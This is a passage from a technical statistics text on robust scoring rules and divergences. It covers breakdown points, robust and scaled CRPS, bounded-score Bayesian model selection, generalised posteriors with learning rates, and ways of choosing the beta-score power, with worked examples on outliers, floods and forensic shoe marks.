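For the straight line, the theoretical breakdown point is 1/2 at every power from just above 0 up to 1, yet at a = 0.05 the estimate failed with 10–15% of outliers. In the theory, the outliers move infinitely far away and spread out without limit, whereas these had a fixed position, typically about 50 standard deviations from the true line. At that distance, a wide curve running between the true line and the outliers can score as well as the correct narrow one. By a rough calculation, this happens for a = 0.05 and 13% of outliers when the wide curve has a standard deviation of about 23. Moving the outliers further away worsens the wide curve's score, but only slowly at such a small power. The estimate would withstand 30% of outliers only if they were about 4,000 standard deviations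 away. The theoretical value of 1/2 is therefore not a safe guide at small powers, because moderately distant outliers are harder to resist than very distant ones.

For the Poisson model, by contrast, the theory understates robustness. At a = 1, it guarantees protection against only 20% of outliers, while the simulated estimates withstood nearly 50%. Jana and colleagues say their bound is probably not sharp. Their assumptions may also fail for logistic regression, because the outcome can only be 0 or 1 and outliers therefore cannot move away from the data.

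An analysis that holds the inputs fixed misses the danger from extreme inputs. Under the beta score, in a straight-line regression with unit error variance and inputs centred at zero, an observation with input x and residual r affects the slope in proportion to x r exp(−ar²/2). This influence is small when the residual is large, but at a moderate residual it grows without limit as the input becomes more extreme. The beta score doesn't prevent this because it reduces an observation's weight only according to how surprising the outcome is.

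### When the model is wrong but no data are bad

Influence functions and breakdown points measure how far bad data move an estimate, but not whether the estimate would be good without the bad data. If the model is wrong, each scoring rule has its own best-fitting parameter, and none of these is the true one.

For example, an analyst might use a normal curve with standard deviation 1 to describe correctly recorded waiting times that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Maximum likelihood puts the centre of the curve at 1, the average waiting time. The beta score puts it at 0.92 for a = 0.1, 0.78 for a = 0.5 and 0.70 for a = 1. Higher values of a give less weight to long waits, which moves the centre closer to a typical wait but makes the fit worse for planning how many staff a service needs.

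A robust fit can also ignore a real group. Suppose the mixture of 80% N(0, 1) and 20% N(5, 1) describes how much patients improve on a new drug. The beta score at a = 0.5 gives an estimated improvement of 0.02, so the drug appears to do nothing, although a fifth of patients improve by about 5 points. Maximum likelihood gives 1, which is the correct average over all patients but describes neither group well. The numbers are the same as in the example with bad readings, so the analyst must know where they came from to decide whether to discard the second group or study it. She should therefore look at the observations with very low weights before reporting the fit. If they form a cluster, a model with two groups is better than either single normal curve.

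Robustness to outliers is a narrower property than robustness to misspecification. A rule that gives improbable observations less weight helps if the model describes most of the data well and the rest are irrelevant to the question. It does not correct a wrong shape, a missing variable or a false assumption of independence. Roy and colleagues do not settle how breakdown points change when the clean data do not follow the model either.

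### Falling influence and multiple minima

The fall in influence that protects the beta score from distant outliers also causes the several local minima found earlier with the faulty instrument. For the normal mean, the slope of the average beta score at μ is proportional to minus the average of (yᵢ − μ) exp(−a(yᵢ − μ)²/2). Each term shrinks towards zero when yᵢ is far from μ, so each group of observations can have its own minimum. With the log score or the CRPS, an observation's pull on μ never weakens with distance, so the slope can change from negative to positive only once and there is a single minimum.

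In the drug example, the average score at a = 1 has minima at 0.002 and 4.96. An analyst who started the search near 5 would conclude that the drug works for nearly everyone. Comparing the scores at the two minima identifies the better fit, because the score is lower near 0, where the group is larger. At a = 0.5, each observation affects the score over a wider range, which removes the second minimum, and a search from either side ends at 0.02. Lower powers make the search easier but give more weight to moderate outliers.

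Keeping the lowest minimum is reliable when one group is clearly larger, but when the groups are almost equal, a tiny change in the data can change which minimum is lower. If the share of patients who improve by 5 points rises from 49% to 51%, the estimate at a = 1 jumps from about 0 to about 5, while the maximum likelihood estimate moves only from 2.45 to 2.55. Two minima with nearly equal scores are therefore good evidence that a single normal curve is the wrong model.

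## Robust rules for comparing forecasts

One outlier can determine how finished forecasts are ranked, just as it can determine how a model is fitted. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, give an example with two models that each forecast two quantities, A and B. The narrow model forecasts N(0, 0.01²) for A and N(5, 0.8²) for B. The wide model forecasts N(0, 0.1²) for A and N(4.9, 0.85²) for B. The outcomes are 0 for A and 0.5 for B.

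| | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Log penalty for A | −3.69 | −1.38 |
| Log penalty for B | 16.52 | 14.15 |
| Average | 6.415 | 6.385 |

The narrow model is clearly better on A, and both models miss B by more than five standard deviations. Yet the wide model has the lower average penalty, because its advantage of 2.36 nats on B slightly exceeds the narrow model's advantage of 2.30 nats on A. If B had been 0.6 instead of 0.5, the narrow model would have had the lower average penalty.

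### The sensitivity index

Bolin and Wallin measure how fast a penalty grows as the outcome moves away from the forecast. A scoring rule has sensitivity α for a given forecast if, for distant outcomes y, the size of the penalty stays between two fixed multiples of |y|^α. The rule's sensitivity index is the largest such α over the forecasts considered. Bolin and Wallin call a rule robust if its penalty is bounded for every forecast, which gives an index of 0.

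For a normal forecast, the log penalty is z²/2 plus a constant, where z is the distance in standard deviations, so its sensitivity is 2. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) has sensitivity 1. But for a Laplace forecast, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides, both rules have sensitivity 1. For a Student's t forecast, the log penalty grows like the logarithm of the distance, which is slower than any positive power but still unbounded.

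A positive index does not rule out a bounded influence function, as the CRPS showed for the normal mean.

### Kernel scores and the robust CRPS

The CRPS belongs to a family called kernel scores, which use distances between outcomes instead of densities. Let X and X′ be independent draws from the forecast f. The CRPS is

S(f, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. Subtracting half the average distance between two draws keeps the forecaster from gaining by announcing less uncertainty than she has. Other kernel scores replace |x − y| with another symmetric function h(x, y). If Y and Y′ are independent draws from g, the divergence is

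D(g, f) = E h(X, Y) − ½ E h(X, X′) − ½ E h(Y, Y′).

With finitely many outcomes, the divergence between f and g equals −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ h(xᵢ, xⱼ), where aᵢ is the difference between the probabilities that f and g give to outcome xᵢ. These differences sum to zero, so the rule is proper if h is conditionally negative definite, meaning that the double sum is never positive when the aᵢ sum to zero. For the CRPS, the divergence is the integral of the squared difference between the two cumulative distribution functions.

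The divergence of a kernel score, unlike the KL divergence, stays the same when f and g are exchanged. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under mild conditions, kernel scores are the only proper rules with this symmetry. Kernel scores are also easy to estimate from simulated draws, so meteorologists can apply the CRPS to a set of weather-model runs that has no density.

To make the CRPS robust, Bolin and Wallin cap the distance at a constant c:

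h(x, y) = min(|x − y|, c).

The capped distance is c minus a triangle-shaped function, max(c − |x − y|, 0). The constant c contributes nothing to the double sum because the aᵢ sum to zero. The triangle is a valid covariance function, so its double sum is the variance of a weighted sum of random variables and cannot be negative. The double sum for the capped distance therefore cannot be positive, which makes the capped rule proper. Its penalty never exceeds c, so its sensitivity index is 0.

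The table shows the penalties for a standard normal forecast. The beta score includes the constant 1/a, as in the earlier comparison of powers.

| Outcome | Log score | CRPS | Robust CRPS, c = 2 | Beta score, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 13.42 | 4.44 | 1.49 | 2.51 |
| 20 | 200.92 | 19.44 | 1.49 | 2.52 |
| Sensitivity | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

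The index can make the CRPS look worse than it is, because a ranking depends on differences between penalties. As the outcome moves away from the forecasts, both forecasters' CRPS penalties grow at the same rate, so the difference between them levels off. In Bolin and Wallin's example, the wide model's CRPS advantage on B is 0.128. If B had been −1,000, that advantage would still be 0.128, but the log-score advantage would have grown to tens of thousands of nats.

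### Forecasts on different scales

The CRPS nevertheless ranks the wide model first in that example, for a different reason. Its penalties are in the units of the outcome, and quantity A varies so little that the narrow model can gain only 0.021 on that quantity. Capping the distance at 2 leaves the wide model barely ahead, while capping it at 1 puts the narrow model first.

The CRPS penalises an error of a given number of standard deviations more when the standard deviation is larger. Bolin and Wallin fitted a regression model to pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm and found that leaving out about 20 of the busiest segments halved the average CRPS. A few observations can therefore dominate an average without being outliers. Users sometimes want this weighting, for example in a model of disease cases by county, where it gives more weight to counties with more people.

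The log score weights such errors equally on every scale, a property that Bolin and Wallin call local scale invariance. They propose a scaled CRPS that also has it:

S(f, y) = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|.

The scaled CRPS ranks the narrow model first, with an average of 1.70 against 2.09, but its sensitivity for a normal forecast is still 1. Capping its distances makes it robust but removes the scale invariance, because the cap is a fixed number of degrees or metres. A cap of 2 degrees has little effect on a forecast with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, for which an error of 1 degree is already extreme. The cap cannot be scaled to the true standard deviation, because that is unknown. In *Choosing the right forecast*, a summary of the work for practitioners, King (2023) reports the researchers' conjecture that it may be impossible for a proper rule to be both robust and locally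 scale invariant.

The beta score has the opposite problem. If the forecast and the true distribution both become k times as wide, the beta-divergence shrinks by a factor of k^a. At a = 0.5, a relative error on a quantity with a standard deviation of 0.01 counts ten times as much as the same relative error on one with a standard deviation of 1. An analyst should put very different quantities on comparable scales before averaging their beta scores.

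Bolin and Wallin also used simulated spatial data with a standard deviation of 1 to test whether each rule scored the correct model better than models with the wrong correlation range. Adding a large random error to one of 100 observations made wrong choices more common, but less so for the capped rules. Robust rules can make parameter estimates less precise, however. When Ólafsdóttir and colleagues used such rules to fit models, the robust CRPS resisted outliers best, but on clean data it gave one parameter a large-sample standard error about seven times as large as the log score did.

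### A limit on what one observation can do

Analysts often compare models by leave-one-out cross-validation. They fit each model to all the observations except one, score its forecast of the one left out, and repeat this for every observation. They usually use the log score. Choi, Spencer and Dey (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence*, replace the log score with another separable Bregman score, chiefly the beta score. They also use this score to fit the models, through a Bayesian posterior in which it replaces the log-likelihood.

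Their scale divides the beta score used so far by 1 + a. Suppose that neither of two forecast densities, f₁ and f₂, ever exceeds B. Then for any outcome y, however extreme, their penalties differ by at most

C = 2B^a/a + [1/(1 + a)] ∫ |f₁^(1+a) − f₂^(1+a)| dx.

The first term bounds the part of the difference that depends on the outcome, and the second bounds the difference between the two integrals. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because two numbers between 0 and B^a differ by at most B^a. The log score has no such limit.

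The limit can be very high when the power a is small. For normal forecasts with standard deviation 1, B is about 0.4 and the first term is 0.8 at a = 1, 2.5 at a = 0.5, 18 at a = 0.1 and 198 at a = 0.01. Knowing that the score is bounded is therefore of little use by itself when a is close to zero.

If a share ε of the data comes from some other distribution h, the expected score difference between the two forecasts is (1 − ε) times its value on clean data plus ε times its value under h. Neither value can exceed C in size, so contamination changes the expected difference by at most 2εC. A forecast whose expected score is better by more than 2εC on clean data therefore still has the better expected score under contamination, whatever h is.

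The bound is cautious. Suppose that the clean data follow N(0, 1), one forecaster announces N(0, 1), and a rival announces N(1, 1). At a = 1, the correct forecast leads by 0.062 and C is 0.94, so the bound guarantees its lead for contamination of up to 3.3%. The forecast in fact keeps its lead under any contamination below about 22%. The most damaging outliers lie at about 1.5, where the rival's density exceeds the correct density by the most. Very distant outliers give neither forecaster an advantage.

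With the log score, the correct forecast leads by an average of 0.5 nats per reading on clean data, but each faulty reading of 20 puts it 19.5 nats behind. The ranking reverses if more than 2.5% of readings are faulty. If the faulty readings are at 1,000, it reverses when more than one reading in 2,000 is faulty.

### Fitting with one score and judging with another

An analyst might fit her models by maximum likelihood and use a robust score only to compare them. Choi and colleagues prove that, in large samples, each model's estimated parameter converges to the best value under the fitting score, and that the analyst then selects the model whose density at that value has the smallest divergence under the comparison score. The result is stable, but the selected model need not be the closest one under either score.

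Suppose the analyst uses readings from the faulty instrument, 5% of which are near 20, to compare two models. The flexible model contains every normal curve with standard deviation 1, and the fixed model always forecasts N(0.5, 1). If she fits and judges with the same score, the flexible model can never be further from the data than the fixed one under any divergence, because it contains the fixed one. With the log score, the best curve in the flexible model is N(1, 1), which beats N(0.5, 1) by 0.125 nats. With the quadratic score, the best curve is practically N(0, 1), which also beats N(0.5, 1).

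However, if she fits with the log score and judges with the quadratic score, she compares N(1, 1) with N(0.5, 1) and selects the fixed model. She would not select that model if she used either score alone for both fitting and judging.

Choi and colleagues therefore use the same score for both steps. They prove that, under regularity conditions, this selects the model with the smallest divergence from g as the sample grows. Their proof requires a bounded score, so it covers the beta score but not the log score.

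This argument applies to models that the analyst can refit. Someone who ranks weather services or contestants in a forecasting tournament receives only finished forecasts. She can score them to find which is closest to the truth under her chosen divergence, regardless of how the forecasters fitted their models.

### A simulation, bacteria and shoe soles

Choi and colleagues simulated data with 80% drawn from N(0, 1) and 20% from N(0, 10²). One candidate model was a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1, which can describe the main group but not the wide one. The other was a Student's t distribution with unknown tail weight and its centre fixed at 3, far from the true centre of 0. They tried sample sizes from 20 to 2,000 and powers from 0 to 0.1, with 100 datasets for each combination.

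As the sample size grew, the t model won in a larger share of datasets under the log score, while the normal model won more often under the larger powers. At 2,000 observations, raising the power greatly reduced the share of the total difference that came from the three most influential observations.

The long-run log penalty of N(0, 1) averages 11.3 nats per observation, and nine-tenths of that comes from the wide group. A t distribution with one degree of freedom centred at 3 averages only about 3.7 nats, because its heavy tails give the wide group's observations more density, even though its centre is wrong.

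Their second study compared curves for the growth rate of the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* at different temperatures, using 85 measurements between about 0 and 39 °C. The bilinear curve rises in a straight line to a peak and then falls in another straight line. The Analytis-Kontodimas curve is smooth and has one fewer parameter. A third curve was not competitive.

| | Log score | Beta score |
|---|---|---|
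| Leading curve | Bilinear, by 16.09 (standard error 7.70) | Analytis-Kontodimas, at every power tried |
| Share of the total absolute difference from the three most influential observations | 21% | 5.3% at a = 1 |

If all 85 observations had counted equally, three of them would have contributed 3.5%. The log-score lead is only about two standard errors, so it is not secure. But the study does not identify the three influential measurements as errors, and no independent evidence shows which curve is closer to the truth. The curves differ most near the temperature limits, where growth can collapse quickly, and a biologist studying heatwaves might want those measurements to count heavily.

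The third study has one obvious outlier. Shoe soles gather cuts and holes with wear, and forensic scientists use the positions of these marks to tell apart shoes of the same make and size. Choi and colleagues used a synthetic version of a real database, with five soles and 125 marks on each. Every model gave a probability to each of 11,472 positions on a sole. Some models ignored the tread pattern, while the others used it and assumed that marks appear only where the sole touches the ground.

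The models that ignored the tread scored better than those that used it under the log score, but worse under every positive power tried. One mark on one shoe was at a position that didn't touch the ground, and neither did its immediate neighbours. That mark accounted for most of the total absolute difference in log score between the two models that also allowed for regional differences across the sole.

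The size of the mark's penalty was largely arbitrary. Choi and colleagues had given "impossible" positions a log-weight of −500, so the penalty was roughly 500 nats. To offset it, the tread would have had to improve the forecasts of the other 624 marks by an average of nearly 0.8 nats each. A log-weight of −1,000 would have doubled the penalty with no practical change to the forecast.

An analyst could also keep the log score and change the forecast, for example by mixing 99% of a tread-based forecast with 1% of a uniform distribution over all positions. The penalty for the unexpected mark is then at most 14 nats, and the total penalty for the other 624 marks rises by at most 6.3 nats. This removes nearly all of the original penalty. It works when the analyst can change the models, but not when she is judging other people's finished forecasts.

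As a side effect, higher powers in this study also flattened the fitted differences between regions of the sole and reduced the advantage of the models that included those differences. Choi and colleagues recommend reporting the comparison for a range of powers, including the log score, and treating a change in ranking as a sign that the result is sensitive to the choice of divergence.

### When the extreme outcome is real

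A bounded penalty can be a drawback when the purpose of a forecast is to warn of extreme outcomes, such as floods. If a flood occurs, a model that gave it zero probability is penalised only slightly more than one that gave it a low probability.

Suppose that one forecaster gives a 1% chance of a major flood every year for a century, another gives a chance of one in a million, and one flood occurs. Their total log penalties are 5.6 and 13.8 nats, and their total Brier penalties are 1.98 and 2.00. The better flood forecaster still wins under the Brier score, but if both also forecast something else, such as ordinary rainfall, and her rival's Brier penalty for that is lower by just 0.0003 a year, the rival has the lower total.

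The same objection applies to the simulation by Choi and colleagues. About 12% of its outcomes are more than 5 units from zero, while the N(0, 1) forecast gives such outcomes a probability of about one in 1.7 million. N(0, 1) is the better description of the process if the wide group consists of instrument faults. But if the numbers are daily losses at a bank, N(0, 1) badly understates the risk of large losses, and the off-centre t distribution may be much safer.

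In a supplementary simulation in the same paper, Choi and colleagues generated uncontaminated counts that varied more than a Poisson model allows. They compared a model that had the right kind of variability but omitted a predictor with a Poisson model that included all the predictors. With the log score, the Poisson model won less often as the sample grew. Raising the power to 0.2 and 0.4 made it win more often. The robust score gave less weight to large counts to which the Poisson model assigned almost no probability, even though those counts were genuine.

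If a model assigns almost zero probability to a mark at some position on a shoe, then finding one there on both a print and a suspect's shoe looks like overwhelming evidence. If the model is overconfident, that evidence could help convict an innocent person.

A defender of bounded scores can answer that they are still strictly proper, so a forecaster can't improve her expected score by hiding a risk she knows about. The log penalty is also a poor measure of harm. An unprepared town suffers the same damage whether its model gave the flood a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻⁵⁰, but the log penalty is about 92 nats larger for 10⁻⁵⁰. One extreme event is also weak evidence about which of two models forecasts extremes better, particularly if both gave it absurdly small probabilities.

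These answers justify a bounded score for judging forecasts of ordinary conditions, but not as the only score when the user cares mainly about extremes. Real forecasts are imperfect, and a bounded score can rank a model first for small improvements on ordinary days. A user concerned with extremes should also report the log score, or separately score the event she cares about, such as the river rising above five metres.

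Someone comparing flood forecasts has to score the forecast for every day, including days without a flood. If she scored only the flood days, a forecaster would do best by predicting a flood every day, so the rule would not be proper.

### Separating errors from rare events

The choice of score therefore depends on whether the extreme value really occurred. Evaluators cannot determine this from the forecast, and if they discarded every outcome to which a model assigned a low probability, they would fail to penalise the model when that probability was too low.

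The useful test of an extreme reading is to compare it with an independent record of the same occasion. A flood, unlike a broken sensor, also raises the level at a second gauge, wets the fields and appears in photographs. For a laboratory measurement, the equivalent is to repeat it under the same conditions.

A calculation shows how much a second record can add. Suppose a flood occurs on 1% of the occasions in question, each gauge falsely reports a flood, or misses a real one, once in 1,000 readings, and the faults are independent.

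| Evidence | Approximate odds |
|---|---|
| One gauge, which reports a flood | 10 to 1 that the flood is real |
| Two gauges, both reporting a flood | 10,000 to 1 that the flood is real |
| Two gauges, only one reporting a flood | 100 to 1 that the report is an error |

Two gauges that share a power supply or a computer program may fail together, and their agreement then proves much less.

If the extreme value was an error, the analyst can remove that occasion for every forecaster and use the log score on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair as long as the faults do not depend on the true outcome. If gauges tend to break in floods, removing the broken readings also removes floods, which favours forecasters who understate the risk of flooding. If the extreme value was real, it should stay in the record with its full log penalty.

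The analyst should make this decision without knowing which forecaster it helps, ideally under rules she wrote down before the outcomes arrived. Often no second record exists, or there are too many observations to check by hand. A bounded score is most useful in these cases, alongside the log score. If the two scores rank the forecasters differently, she can first check the observations where the forecasters' log penalties differ most.

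## Bayesian updating with a robust score, and choosing the power

A Bayesian analysis multiplies a prior by the likelihood of the data to get the posterior, a distribution over θ. If the model is wrong, the posterior concentrates around the θ whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from g, so outliers affect it as they affect maximum likelihood. With 1,000 readings from the faulty instrument and a vague prior, the posterior has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.03, so the analyst becomes almost certain of a poor estimate.

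### Replacing the likelihood with a score

In 2016 Bissiri, Holmes and Walker showed how to update beliefs with any loss in place of the negative log-likelihood. With a scoring rule as the loss, the generalised posterior is

π(θ | data) ∝ π(θ) exp(−w Σ S(f_θ, yᵢ)),

where π(θ) is the prior and w > 0 is a constant called the learning rate. With the log score and w = 1, the exponential is the likelihood and the formula is Bayes' rule.

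Jewson explains the generalised posterior as the distribution q over θ that minimises w times the average total score under q, plus the KL divergence from q to the prior. The first term favours parameters that fit the data, and the second keeps q close to the prior. Bissiri and his co-authors chose KL for the second term because no other choice makes the order of the data irrelevant. With KL, updating on Monday's data and then on Tuesday's gives the same posterior as updating on both together.

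*Robust Bayes estimation using the density power divergence* (Ghosh and Basu, 2016) applies this idea to the beta score. It proves that the posterior is approximately normal in large samples and that its mean agrees with the ordinary beta-score estimate. The simulations drew 50 observations from N(5, 1), replaced 10% of them with the value 8, and used a flat prior. The posterior mean was too high by 0.30 on average under the log score, 0.24 at a = 0.1 and 0.08 at a = 0.5. On clean data, the mean squared error was 0.021 under the log score and 0.025 at a = 0.5.

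Statisticians disagree about whether the result still expresses beliefs. Ghosh and Basu concede that it is not a posterior in the usual probabilistic sense. Jewson and colleagues (2018) call it a valid statement of belief about the best-fitting parameter, and say the analyst should be prepared to bet on it. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) treats the update as a coherent way to make decisions, but as belief only if the loss is a log-likelihood. Anyone who bets on a generalised posterior also needs to justify the choice of w, which determines the odds.

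### The learning rate

Multiplying a score by 10 does not change which θ is best, but in large samples it divides the variance of the generalised posterior by 10. This problem does not arise with a likelihood, because a density has to integrate to 1, which fixes its scale.

Many Bayesian papers divide the beta score by 1 + a, so that it approaches the log score as a approaches 0, and then set w = 1. *On default priors for robust Bayesian estimation with divergences* (Nakagawa and Hashimoto, 2020) also sets w = 1, with a similarly scaled gamma score. However, the beta score depends on the units of the data. Suppose an analyst estimates the mean of clean normal data at a = 0.5, with a flat prior and a known standard deviation of 1 centimetre. Her 95% intervals contain the true mean 99.8% of the time if she records the data in centimetres, but 67% of the time if she records the same data in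 metres.

The scale also affects how much the prior counts. Ghosh and Basu found that in small samples their posteriors stayed closer to the prior mean at higher powers. They present this reliance on the prior as a feature of the method, but it largely results from setting w = 1. At a = 0.8, with a standard deviation of 1, each observation gets about 20% of the weight it has in an ordinary posterior, although the beta-score estimate keeps 72% of the precision of maximum likelihood.

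Most methods for setting w are designed to match the width of the posterior to the sampling variation of the estimate. With one parameter, the posterior variance is about 1/(nwK) and the sandwich variance is J/(nK²), so they match at w = K/J. Lyddon, Holmes and Walker extended this to several parameters by matching a measure of total information. Syring and Martin adjust w until the posterior regions have the intended coverage in resampled data, which requires many fits. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) compares these approaches and proposes another that minimises a weighted Fisher divergence.

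For the faulty instrument and the log score, K/J is about 1/20. Using this rate gives the posterior the sandwich standard error of 0.14 but leaves its centre at 1, and moving the centre requires a different score or model.

A single learning rate w usually cannot be right for every parameter. For a normal model at a = 0.5 and σ = 1, the right value is 2.44 for the mean and 2.83 for the standard deviation. These are close enough for a compromise to work well, but the gap can be much larger in other models. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) avoids the problem by shifting and rescaling draws from the posterior. In large samples, the corrected draws have the right spread whatever w the analyst used.

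*Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) tested the effect of w by multiplying a calibrated learning rate by factors from 0.25 to 4, using a version of the Fisher divergence for discrete data. Lower rates gave unnecessarily wide intervals, and higher rates gave intervals that missed the true value far too often.

### Posterior influence

The influence function describes how one point affects an estimate. Its Bayesian counterpart describes how the point affects the whole posterior. Move a share ε of the data to y, and let d(θ) = S(f_θ, y) − S(f_θ, g) be the extra penalty that θ receives at y. The posterior influence function is the relative rate of change of the posterior density at θ, evaluated at ε = 0:

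PI(θ, y) = −nw [d(θ) − E d],

where E d is the average of d over the posterior. If θ does worse than average at y, its density falls.

For a normal mean with variance 1, true mean μ₀ and a flat prior, the log score with w = 1 gives n(y − μ₀)(θ − μ₀), which grows without limit as y moves away from μ₀. With the beta score, d(θ) is bounded because f^a lies between 0 and its value at the centre. So at any given sample size, a tiny share of outliers has a limited effect on the posterior, however far away they are.

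The influence on the posterior mean is −nw times the posterior covariance between θ and d(θ). In large samples this approaches the ordinary influence function and w cancels, because the posterior variance is proportional to 1/w. The learning rate w therefore changes the width of the posterior but hardly changes how far an outlier moves its centre.

An analyst can estimate these covariances from posterior draws, which takes much less computation than refitting the model to resampled data. *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) uses them to estimate the sampling variance of one chosen quantity, and then sets w to match it.

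### Two models that look alike

Jewson and colleagues (2024) asked whether a robust score also protects an analyst from arbitrary details of her model. An expert can often state a median and quartiles, but hardly anyone can state the probability of an event in the far tails. Their normal model and their t model with five degrees of freedom have the same quartiles and look almost the same, and the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most 0.043.

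They fitted both models to the 1,000 observations from the 90/10 mixture, first with the log score and then with the beta score at β = 1.22, or a = 0.22. They compared the resulting predictions using the energy distance, which, like the CRPS divergence, depends on average distances between random draws. The energy distance was 0.125 between the two log-score predictions and 0.002 between the two beta-score predictions. Both beta-score fits followed the main component. The gamma score gave practically the same results at this power.

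Their theorems help to explain the difference. To guarantee similar predictions under the log score, the two models' log-densities must be close wherever data might occur. Here they differ by 34 nats ten units from the centre. For the beta score, the theorem assumes that

- each distribution in one model has a partner in the other within a total variation of ε,
- no density involved exceeds some limit M,
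- a is between 0 and 1, and there are enough data for both posteriors to have concentrated.

The beta-divergences from g to the two predictions, on the scale divided by 1 + a, then differ by at most

ε M^a (1 + 3a)/(a(1 + a)),

plus terms that vanish as the sample grows. A similar bound, with 3 + a in place of 1 + 3a, applies if the model stays the same and the distribution of the data changes by up to ε. Both bounds become infinite as a approaches 0.

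The guarantee is numerically weak. At a = 0.22, with ε = 0.043 and M = 0.4 (about the height of a standard normal curve), the bound is 0.22, while the divergence between N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) on the same scale is 0.29. Two predictions can also be equally far from g without being close to each other. A further theorem limits the divergence between them, but the limit is small only if the model is close to g. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of stability than the bounds are.

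The applied examples suggest that the benefit depends on the tails of the data. Jewson and colleagues reused the two cancer datasets from Jewson and Rossell's study. On the heavy-tailed dataset, the normal and t models gave very different results under the log score but similar results under the beta score at a = 0.34. On the other, which suited a normal model, the selected power was only 0.03 and both scores gave stable results, though the log score was marginally more stable for the regression coefficients.

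Jewson and colleagues also fitted mixtures of normal curves to the velocities of 4,215 galaxies. The table shows how much adding another component changed the predictions, measured in total variation.

| Number of components | Log score | a = 0.25 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

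Stable predictions can still be inaccurate. An extra component might describe a real group of galaxies, and then the predictions ought to change. Jewson and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions would be most stable if the power were raised until the data no longer affected the posterior.

### Choosing the power by estimated error

Warwick (2002), in *Selecting tuning parameters in minimum distance estimators*, argued that practitioners rarely used these methods because a badly chosen power could make them worse than simpler alternatives. She proposed choosing the power that minimises the estimated mean squared error. In the version that Warwick and Jones published in 2005, the criterion for a single parameter is

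(θ̂_a − θ_P)² + estimated variance of θ̂_a.

Here θ̂_a is the estimate at power a, and θ_P is a robust pilot estimate used in place of the unknown true value. With several parameters, the analyst adds up the squared differences and the variances.

The best power depends on where the outliers are as well as how many there are. With 1,000 readings, a known standard deviation of 1 and a pilot at the true mean, the criterion is lowest at about a = 0.04 when 5% of the readings are near 20. This small power is enough to remove such distant readings. When the faulty readings are near 4, the best power is about 0.5.

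The pilot can determine which power is selected. If the pilot is the estimate at a = 0.5, the first term is zero at that power, which pulls the choice towards it. *Robust inference for intermittently-monitored step-stress tests under Weibull lifetime distributions* (2022) cites a study in which the selected estimates were very close to the pilot. In 2021, Basak, Basu and Jones therefore proposed using the selected estimate as the next pilot and repeating until the selected power stops changing. They found that, in many models, every robust pilot in the beta-score family led to the same final power.

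*Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (2026) uses this iterated method for tests in which engineers raise the stress on a device until it fails. It starts at a = 0.5 and measures errors in the logarithms of the failure rates, which puts the two parameters on comparable scales. Otherwise the parameter with the larger numerical errors could dominate the sum.

### Choosing the power by Hyvärinen score

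Like Jewson and Rossell with Tukey's loss, Sugasawa and Yonekura (2021, *On Selection Criteria for the Tuning Parameter in Robust Divergence*) treat exp(−S) as a density and choose the power with the lowest average Hyvärinen score. This requires neither the pilot nor the variance formula, so it also works for models whose variance is hard to calculate, such as regressions with a penalty on large coefficients.

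Sugasawa and Yonekura compared the methods on 5,000 simulated normal datasets for each share of outliers, with the outliers shifted by seven standard deviations. The table gives the average power selected.

| Share of outliers | Hyvärinen score | Warwick and Jones | Iterated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 15% | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

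They argue that the older methods choose unnecessarily high powers and lose efficiency. In this simulation, however, the Hyvärinen and iterated methods had the same typical error in the estimated mean, to three significant figures, at every share of outliers. A fixed power of 0.3 increased the error by at most 2%. With 15% outliers, a fixed power of 0.1 made the error seven times as large, and its 95% intervals contained the true mean in only 0.1% of datasets. Avoiding too small a power mattered far more here than how it was selected.

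Simon Newcomb's measurements of the speed of light, which contain two outliers, gave a similar result. The Hyvärinen method selected a power of 0.09 and the iterated method 0.23, but the fitted normal curves were almost the same.

The Hyvärinen method also depends on the units, because rescaling the data multiplies the beta score by a constant and so changes the shape of exp(−S). For clean normal data, raising a from 0 to 0.1 worsens the Hyvärinen score by 0.05/σ² if σ = 1 and by 0.25/σ² if σ = 100. The analyst should therefore rescale the data first, as with the log-cosh score.

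Another option is to choose the power and learning rate together. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) estimates both from separate calibration data. In an experiment with a time-series model, this gave better estimates than choosing the power alone with the learning rate fixed at 1, but hardly better than choosing the learning rate alone.

### Why raw beta scores cannot choose the power

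Fitting the model at several powers and keeping the power with the lowest average beta score doesn't work, because the penalty is on a different scale at each power. The table shows the expected penalty of a perfect forecast when the data follow N(0, 1).

| Power a | Beta score | Beta score plus 1/a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −8.70 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | −1.03 | 0.97 |
| 1 | −0.28 | 0.72 |

The forecast is the same in every row, but the smallest power appears best in the middle column and the largest appears best in the last. The two columns differ only by a constant that has no effect on any fit. Testing on new data would not help, because the values in the table are exact long-run averages.

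To choose the power a, the analyst needs a criterion that reflects her purpose, such as the estimated error of a parameter. Judging every fit by the beta score at one fixed power, say 0.5, would put the fits on the same scale. In large samples, however, the fit at a = 0.5 has the lowest expected score at that power by definition, so she would only recover the power she chose for the comparison.

### Reporting a range of powers

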